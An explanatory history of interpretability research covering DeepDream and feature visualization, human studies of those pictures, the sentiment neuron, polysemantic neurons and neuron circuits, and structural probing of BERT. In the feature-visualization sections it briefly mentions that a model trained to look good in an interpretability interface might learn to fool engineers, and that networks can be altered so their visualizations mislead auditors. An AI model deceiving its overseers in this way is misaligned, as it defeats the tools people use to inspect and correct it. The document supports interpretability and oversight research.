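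The public first read about the technique in June, in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). *Inceptionism* opened with how little anyone understood about why some networks work and others don't. It summed up the amplifying loop as an instruction to the network: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Before introducing that loop, it used ordinary activation maximization to produce a banana from noise and explained why an engineer might care. People train a network on examples and hope it learns the essentials, such as that a fork has a handle and a few tines, and generating a picture of the network's "fork" is one way to check whether it has.

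In the 2015 blog post "Inceptionism: Going Deeper into Neural Networks", Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka generated images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it, and suggested that such pictures could help engineers correct mistakes in training. They did not report retraining the network to see whether the arms disappeared.

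The post listed several uses: understanding how networks classify images, improving their design, checking what they have learned during training, and perhaps giving artists a new tool. Two weeks later the same three people released the code. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described it as a visualization tool for understanding networks and treated the art as a welcome extra.

Google had not planned DeepDream, and work on SafeSearch did not require it. The failed attempt at super-resolution connects it slightly to capabilities research, which also produced the classifier it ran on. But Mordvintsev was trying to find out how these networks work, as were most of the people whose methods he built on, so DeepDream is a better example of curiosity leading to an interpretability method than of a capabilities project happening to produce one.

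### Making the pictures readable

Google's *Feature Visualization* (2017) announced an article of the same title in the online journal Distill and presented the work as a continuation of DeepDream. In the article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. A channel is one detector applied at all positions in the image. The pictures suggested a progression from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

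Getting such pictures takes a lot of engineering, because a search with no constraints fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Several groups had already worked on the problem. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, combined several new constraints because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize.

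Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted these constraints, or regularizers, into families. Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but they suppress real edges along with the noise. Another family shifts, resizes or rotates the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, a second model trained on real images that confines the search to plausible ones, but it can be hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second model.

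The recipe in "Feature Visualization" ran for 2,560 steps. Each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again. The recipe also represented the image as a combination of waves of different frequencies, with the colours decorrelated, which made it harder for fine noise to dominate the image.

Images already in the dataset can also excite a neuron, but "Feature Visualization" (2017) argues that optimizing an image separates the causes of the neuron's response from things that merely accompany them. If dogs' eyes always appear with dogs' faces, photographs alone may not reveal which one the neuron responds to, whereas a generated picture can contain one without the other.

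A single visualization can also be too narrow. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that activated this neuron included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. As with word vectors, some arithmetic also worked on neurons. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic.

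*Feature Visualization* stated that the technique would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Its sequel, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), combined it with other techniques. For any spot in a photograph, the sequel's interface listed the most active neurons and showed each one's picture in place of its index number, a display called a semantic dictionary. The interface also estimated how much a neuron contributed to the final answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A user could thus find that a "floppy ear" detector had pushed the network towards "Labrador retriever". Since thousands of neurons are too many to read, a further step grouped those that tended to be active together.

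By this point safety had become an explicit reason for the work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* expressed hope for meaningful human oversight and for AI systems that are "fair, safe, and aligned", and it acknowledged conversations with several AI safety researchers on the subject. It traced many of its ideas to interfaces that Mordvintsev had built in 2015. It also warned that if engineers trained a model to look good in such an interface, the model might learn to fool them. An accompanying blog post with the same title (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) released the code as Lucid, a library that could produce both feature visualizations and DeepDream art. Feature visualizations then became a standard tool in research on circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out a function in a vision model.

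### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether people learned much from the generated pictures about neurons in the middle of a network. In an experiment at the University of Tübingen, participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, some that excited it strongly and some that excited it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. In some trials the reference images were generated with the 2017 Distill method, and in others they were real photographs.

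With generated pictures, people were right 82% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, which were meant to be a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers chose for their readable pictures gave only slightly better results than random ones, so the published examples had been reasonably representative. When participants saw just one reference image, the scores fell to about 65% for generated pictures and 73% for photographs.

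Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test questions are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles real images. That seems right for most purposes, but it leaves open whether generated pictures are better at isolating causes, which was the main argument for using them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes rather than whole faces should have found this easy.

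| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated pictures | 68% |
| Photographs, or other mixed or blurred images | 66–67% |

The differences among the kinds of reference image were too small to be meaningful. Even the two lead researchers, who also took the test, did about equally well with all of them. Generated pictures therefore help a little, but the test showed no sign of the special causal insight that *Feature Visualization* had claimed for them. Showing generated pictures and photographs together did not help noticeably either.

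*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later critiqued the first kind of test. It replaced the strongly exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have told participants almost nothing. People still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, because the weakly exciting references showed what the unit did not respond to and let them get some answers right by elimination. Such tests therefore overstate how well people understand a unit, and do so by different amounts for different models, which matters most when comparing models. Elimination doesn't obviously explain why photographs beat generated pictures, since participants could use it with either.

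### Pictures that mislead

A feature visualization can look convincing but reveal little about how a network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are unrelated to its normal behaviour. This matters to outside auditors, but few researchers have to worry about such tampering, so they also examined an unaltered InceptionV1.

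They reasoned that a good generated picture of a cat should activate much the same neurons as a photograph of a cat, so they compared the activations that the two produced in each layer. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those of two photographs from the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those of two photographs from different classes. The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a generated cat's activations resembled a real cat's about as much as a flower's or a pizza's did. It rose only in the last third. A mismatch in the early layers is not very surprising, since it could reflect differences in fine texture, but it extended to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The check covered only pictures made for the final layer, where each unit's correct class is known.

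Feature visualization searches for an input where a unit's activation peaks, but knowing that peak reveals little about the rest of the function. For example, two units that look at one pixel might both give 0 for black and 1 for white, while for mid-grey one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. Their most and least exciting images are identical. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that for neural networks in general, nobody can guarantee a prediction from those extremes that beats always guessing the midpoint. Such a guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

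This result concerns the worst case. Borowski's participants did predict how real units respond fairly well from generated pictures, although their test used photographs near the extremes of activation, where such pictures should be most informative. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for forming hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them, and want researchers to combine it with photographs and other evidence. For example, the arm in the dumbbell pictures was a good reason to suspect the training data, and the next step would have been to test the classifier on dumbbells lying on the floor.

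### Use in 2025 and 2026

Much current work on vision models uses real images to interpret features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly as a common method, but finds it inadequate for features in early layers, which often respond to a single small patch. It therefore shows the patches alone, borrowing from research on language models, where features are commonly interpreted by looking at the tokens that activate them most.

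Researchers still use generated pictures alongside real photographs. In new tests, Colin and colleagues gave participants one generated picture, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active. Participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear, or described the feature in words. The study covered six vision transformers and had 377 participants after quality checks. All four general-purpose models had less interpretable features than an older-style classifier of the same size. Because every participant saw all three kinds of explanation, the experiment can't show how much the generated picture contributed.

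The basic algorithm has changed little. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same gradient step that Erhan's group used in 2009. Regularization is still a problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases from outside the model. It also criticizes newer methods that steer an image generator with text prompts, because turning an image into a prompt loses information. It proposes a way to use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, without this loss.

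The method has also been used in neuroscience, the field Erhan and colleagues compared it to. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied it to models that predict activity in the human visual cortex from a network's activations. They generated images to maximize the predicted response of a chosen brain region, then showed the images to people in a brain scanner to check that the region responded.

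## The sentiment neuron

Feature visualization starts with a neuron and looks for an input that excites it. In 2017 three researchers at OpenAI did the reverse, more or less by accident. They wanted a model whose internal state would help sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and found that they could do most of the sorting with a single neuron.

### Predicting the next byte

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) wanted to know whether a model that only learns to predict the next byte of text, usually one letter, space or punctuation mark in English, would form representations good enough to classify sentiment. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had shown that predicting words produces useful word vectors, and the OpenAI team hoped to get similarly useful representations of longer texts. It wasn't obvious that this would work,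 because the model was trained on the low-level task of spelling out words, and a reviewer's opinion is a high-level property.

Earlier sentence representations learned without labels had performed worse than systems trained on labelled examples of each task. Radford and colleagues suspected that the training text partly explained this. One well-known model had been trained on books, and novels contain little about how well products work. They therefore trained their model on 82 million Amazon product reviews (38 billion bytes), which were close to the sentiment analysis task.

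Their model was a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which each unit has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its old value it keeps and how much new information it takes in. The multiplicative variant learned faster than a standard LSTM in the team's trials. The team trained the model for one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors.

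To classify a new text, the researchers ran the model over it and recorded the final values of its 4,096 units. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is positive. This classifier is a probe, although the team used it to measure how useful the representation was.

The model was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the model needed only 11 labelled examples to match an earlier convolutional network and 232 to match the 30-model system, both of which had used 6,920.

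### How the L1 penalty led to the unit

A classifier with 4,096 weights and a few dozen labelled reviews can easily fit accidents of the sample. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss. With an L1 penalty, training minimizes

loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where λ is again the penalty's weight. The more common L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values.

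Suppose a classifier can use only four units, λ is 1, and moving any weight a distance d from its best unpenalized value raises the loss by d². The best weights are then as follows.

| Penalty | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| L1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.0 | 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

For unit 2, keeping the weight at 0.3 would add 0.3 in L1 penalty, while dropping it to zero raises the loss by only 0.09, so the weight goes to zero. Under L2, a weight of 0.15 adds 0.0225 in loss and 0.0225 in penalty. The total of 0.045 is less than 0.09, so the weight stays small but nonzero. L1 leaves a short list of units that someone can look at one by one.

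Radford and colleagues chose L1 because it was more accurate when labels were scarce, not to make the classifier readable. But the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out when they checked how much each contributed. Its final values for IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. The researchers then discarded the other 4,095 units and called a review positive if this unit's value was above a threshold.

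| Method | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| A strong earlier classifier based on short word sequences | 91.87% |
| Threshold on the sentiment unit | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best published result at the time | 94.09% |

OpenAI also tracked the unit's value through reviews, character by character. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused big shifts. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. So the unit did more than respond to emotional words as they appeared.

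A revised version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), reports on a second model, trained with nearly the same settings to check whether the original result was luck. Its best single unit scored 92.42%, which the team took as a sign that such networks converge on a sentiment unit. This is decent evidence for this architecture trained on these reviews, but the two models provide little evidence about other kinds of model.

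### Overwriting the unit

The model predicts the next byte, so it can also write reviews. Radford and colleagues had it generate text with the sentiment unit fixed at 1 or −1 at every step. Fixing the unit at 1 produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at −1 produced "A waste of time and money."

This is a causal test, six years before Activation Addition, and it changed just one number at each step. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper prints only five random samples for each setting. It doesn't report how many reviews came out as intended or compare the results with overwriting some other unit. Some samples from the negative setting also contain praise. The researchers suggested that this was because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

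The researchers said they did not know why the model stored sentiment so neatly. One likely reason is that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. Another possible reason is that the LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage the network to represent a concept in one unit instead of spreading it over many.

### From one unit to a method

The discovery was about one particular network, but other people could reuse the procedure of fitting a sparse probe, looking at the units it relies on, and overwriting them to see what changes.

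Researchers had looked at single units before, and the paper describes the sentiment unit as a scaled-up example of the neurons that Karpathy had found. But sentiment is more abstract than the quotation marks that one of Karpathy's neurons tracked, and the overwriting experiment was easy to understand and repeat. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), by Dalvi and colleagues, lists the sentiment neuron among earlier analyses of specific units. By the time *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reviewed this history, researchers had also found neurons in translation models that tracked brackets or verb tense.

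Other researchers worked on measuring how much a unit matters. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) applied one such measure to the 256 filters of a sentiment classifier, using about 4,000 sentences. Almost every filter contributed to only positive or only negative judgements. This is less striking than finding a sentiment unit in a model trained only to predict bytes, because this network was trained to classify sentiment.

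People who mainly wanted accuracy had little reason to single out the unit. *SeerNet at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (2018), an entry in a competition on emotion in tweets, used all 4,096 numbers as input. The more important lesson for capabilities research was that predicting text at a large enough scale teaches a model useful things without labels. In its post, OpenAI proposed training large next-step predictors on large amounts of data, and it ended the paper by encouraging more research on language modelling. A year later, Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues published the first GPT model, which learned from unlabelled text before training on specific tasks. The experiment thus contributed to both the interpretation of single neurons and the line of models that interpretability researchers now spend much of their time studying.

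The method therefore came more directly out of capabilities research than DeepDream did, since the team had a benchmark to beat and beat it. They could have reported the 91.8% result without knowing which unit held the sentiment, but they looked because they were curious why so few labels were enough.

### Was sentiment really in one neuron?

Radford and colleagues noted that using all 4,096 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points over the single unit. They inferred that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. But this doesn't follow, because the other units might also hold the same information.

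Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the classifier relied on the sentiment unit by removing it. The classifier did only slightly worse without the unit and sometimes did better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units outperformed one using only the sentiment unit.

An L1 penalty can hide this kind of duplication. Suppose unit A is always 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while unit B is always 0.9 and −0.9 respectively. To produce a score of 1.8, the classifier needs a weight of 1.8 on A or 2 on B. The weight on A incurs a smaller penalty, so B gets a weight of zero even though it carries the same information. If someone deletes A and retrains the classifier, the classifier can use B instead, and accuracy stays the same. The units an L1 probe selects are therefore enough for the task, but units it leaves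 out may also be enough.

The re-analysis does not contradict the overwriting experiment, because a unit can influence the text a model generates even when other units encode the same information. Some specialized units are also harder to replace. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) found that dropping an arbitrary neuron from an LSTM did little harm, while dropping neurons specialized for a label clearly reduced accuracy on that label.

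Donnelly and Roegiest also used adversarial examples to show that the 4,096 numbers depend heavily on the end of a text. The OpenAI team had suspected this because their results were weaker on long reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all the training data it reached 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that counts short word sequences.

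The Yelp reviews also showed how narrow the training data was. Hospitality and location matter in restaurant reviews but rarely come up in product reviews. On a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings, with sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", the model did much worse than earlier systems. Tracking sentiment is unusually useful for a network trained only on reviews, so the sentiment unit is weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would represent the same concept.

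*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small, a transformer trained on varied web text, and found that sentiment lies along a direction in the activations that pass between layers. Many neurons each contribute a small part, and some have recognizable roles. One responds to words like "however" when they follow something negative, another to negative words after a contraction such as "don't", and a third to the phrase "not hesitate". Spreading sentiment across many neurons fits the guess about LSTM gates, which have no counterpart in the activations passed between GPT-2 Small's layers.

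### Polysemantic neurons

A more general objection is that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) call these neurons polysemantic in *PURE*. The standard example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", in the original description quoted by Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

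If a neuron responds to several features, its activation is hard to interpret and overwriting it has side effects. For example, overwriting the activation of a neuron that responds to both sentiment and dates would affect both. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

Two results from 2023 suggested that most neurons in language models were uninterpretable. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI used a language model to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and counted about 1.7% as interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field moved on to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite activations as a long list of candidate features with only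 a few active at once.

A person can also interpret a neuron too narrowly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a neuron that researchers took for a "horse racing" neuron because the texts they first looked at happened to be about horses. When they generated new contexts, they found that it responded to racing in general.

### Circuits made of neurons

In 2026 two groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The first was Transluce, a research organization that studies AI systems to support oversight. Its paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as building blocks for circuits.

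Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes a long list of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results into a shorter list. Earlier comparisons had used the shorter list, in which individual coordinates have no special status, but Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves.

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 400,000 MLP neurons. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers scored every neuron by its estimated effect on that preference, kept the top scorers and replaced all the others with their average values. They then measured how much of the preference remained:

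faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"Nothing" here means the preference when every neuron has its average value. If the preference for "are" is 4 points in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse check, setting only the circuit's neurons to their average values to see whether the preference disappeared.

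Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features. A better scoring method closed this gap. It multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by a gradient computed on a simplified copy of the model, in which the non-linear steps act as fixed multipliers. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both checks. The final tests always used the original model.

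A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret. Using neurons directly avoids this error and requires no extra training. A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret, so the team also looked at what the neurons did.

The researchers asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their procedure picked out 257 neurons. Using automatically written descriptions, they selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they turned down the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Adjusting any of the groups except "state" could change the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The 2017 paper described the same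 kind of experiment, in which the sentiment unit was held at a fixed value, but did not include counts like these.

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand before tracing the Texas circuit. Agreement and state capitals are simple tasks, and it is not yet clear how small the circuits are for behaviour that worries safety researchers.

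### "Neural networks are already clean"

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable and that the field misread its main evidence for polysemanticity. He had helped produce that evidence by co-authoring the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron and by starting the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% figure.

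Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face and a car seen at an angle both come to a point. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one feature and comes to detect related ones during training. For example, a language neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

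The essay counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. It estimates that about 90% of these ends have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as "one thing".

Newer models might have neurons with clearer meanings, so the most useful comparison is with the older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to it with current AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model hadn't changed since the 1.7% result, so better tools and a different standard must account for the difference, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

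OpenAI staff greeted the essay as a historic breakthrough, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called it solid work that is overstated in places, and pointed out that the figures in the jump from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. Dean Ball of OpenAI was enthusiastic but warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about their implications. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

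The V-shape neuron shows why that definition matters. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The shared shape explains why one neuron responds to both, which is important for understanding how networks learn. But when the neuron activates, an observer still can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car without looking at other neurons.

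In November, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave firmer measurements. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the rare moments when it responds strongly, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time.

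Random text is an easy comparison, because the label "horse racing" would probably have passed the same test even though the neuron responded to all kinds of racing. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, then replaced the real values in the model with the simulated ones. This undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

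Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even a correct account of what a neuron usually does may leave out what it does in combination with others. A neuron for pointed objects could, in principle, form part of a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would include that role.

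## Linguistic probing of BERT

A probe can read a property from thousands of neurons at once, so it can work even when no single neuron has a clear meaning. Much of the best-known probing research was on BERT, a language model that Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google released in 2018. Google built BERT to raise scores on language tasks, and it improved the best result on GLUE, a standard collection of such tasks, by 7.7 points. But the researchers who probed BERT wanted to know what it had learned about language.

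BERT is a transformer trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. The larger version has 24 layers, each of which represents every token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vector depends on the whole passage, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan", whereas word2vec gives it the same vector in both.

### Where probes came from

Researchers were probing translation models before BERT existed. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked whether a network that translates English into French also learns English grammar. They recorded the network's vector for each English sentence and trained a logistic regression to predict from it whether the sentence was active or passive. The classifier was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for always answering "active". With vectors from a network that only copied English sentences,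 the score was 82.7%. So the translation network had learned something about grammar that the copying network had not.

In 2016 Yossi Adi and colleagues tested whether the vector for a sentence encodes its length, its words and their order. In 2017 Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues looked for information about word forms in translation models, and in 2018 Alexis Conneau and colleagues put together ten probing tasks for sentence vectors.

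In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio studied image classifiers by attaching a separate linear classifier to each layer and measuring how well it could predict the image's class. Predictions were generally more accurate at deeper layers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) credit them with introducing linear probes, although the translation researchers were using much the same technique at the time.

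Researchers also routinely fitted classifiers to a trained network's activations to get good scores, as with OpenAI's sentiment model. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), a probe for grammar differs from an ordinary parser mainly in the researcher's intent.

### The procedure

A researcher who wants to know whether BERT represents parts of speech would do the following:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the experiment can change its weights.
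2. Run it on sentences whose words people have already labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and record each word's activation at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation.
4. Test the classifier on sentences it did not train on.
5. Repeat the process with baselines, such as the activations of an untrained network.

Without the first step, gradient descent could add the property to the model while the researcher was looking for it. The baselines matter because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A classifier could score well by learning each word's usual label, even if the model had learned nothing about grammar.

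### The structural probe

A part of speech labels a single word, but grammar also connects words to each other. In "She reads long books", both "She" and "books" depend on "reads", and "long" depends on "books". Linguists draw these links as a parse tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether BERT's activations contain the whole tree. Hewitt and Manning thought the answer would matter to linguists and to people building better models.

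The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them, so "She" is three links from "long". Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two activations, h_i and h_j, match this number:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

To compute it, one subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds the squares of the result's entries. B is necessary because an activation also carries information about meaning, topic and much else, which B can filter out.

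In the following made-up example each activation has four numbers, and B simply drops the fourth.

| Word | Activation h | Bh | Squared length of Bh |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| reads | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| long | (0, 1, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| books | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
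|---|---|---|---|
| She, reads | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| She, long | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| She, books | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| reads, long | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| reads, books | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| long, books | 1 | 10 | 1 |

To recover the tree, the researcher connects all the words using the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes doing this with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and keeps adding the nearest unconnected word. Starting from "She", the algorithm adds "reads", then "books" (one link from "reads"), and then "long" (one link from "books"), which gives the correct tree. Without B, the two shortest connections would be "She" to "books" and "reads" to "long", both wrong.

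The plain distance between "She" and "long" after B is about 1.73. Squaring it gives about 3, which matches their distance in the tree. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

Distances alone do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. A second probe determines this from each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree. It uses another matrix, trained to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match that depth. In the example, a single matrix happens to work for both probes. "Long" has depth 2 and "books" has depth 1, so "long" depends on "books".

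For real sentences, gradient descent finds the B that minimizes

the sum over sentences of (1/n²) · Σ |tree distance − squared distance|

where the inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence of n words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating. Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on sentences with hand-made trees from the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles. They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier language model based on LSTMs, and with several baselines.

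| Source of the distances | Links placed correctly | Top word found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Those vectors averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Those vectors passed through a random, untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

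The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline because it mixes information between words without having learned anything about language. BERT-large beats it by almost 23 points, which is good evidence that much of the tree structure in BERT-large's vectors comes from training. The structure is also compact, since letting B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers per word did not improve the trees, although BERT-large itself uses 1,024 per word.

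### What the structural probe leaves out

Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation for a general audience, notes that the recovered trees contain mistakes no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. But the probe kept subjects close to their verbs in the tree even when several other nouns came between them in the sentence.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more complicated probe would recover better trees, but they kept theirs simple because they were testing a strict claim about the geometry of the activations. A probe's score depends on its training objective and the measure used, as well as on the model. With multilingual BERT, a probe of the same size trained as a parser placed 11.1 percentage points more of the English links correctly than the structural probe did, but the structural probe better matched the distances between all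 pairs of words.

The distances also omit the type of each link. In the example, "She" and "books" are both one link from "reads", so the distances don't distinguish the subject from the object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) tries to recover the types and directions of the links as well as the links themselves.

A later result suggests that the geometry is not specific to English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a single linear probe that recovered tree distances from multilingual BERT across the languages tested. The choice of grammar also matters, since BERT and ELMo matched one standard way of drawing dependency trees better than a rival one in most languages.

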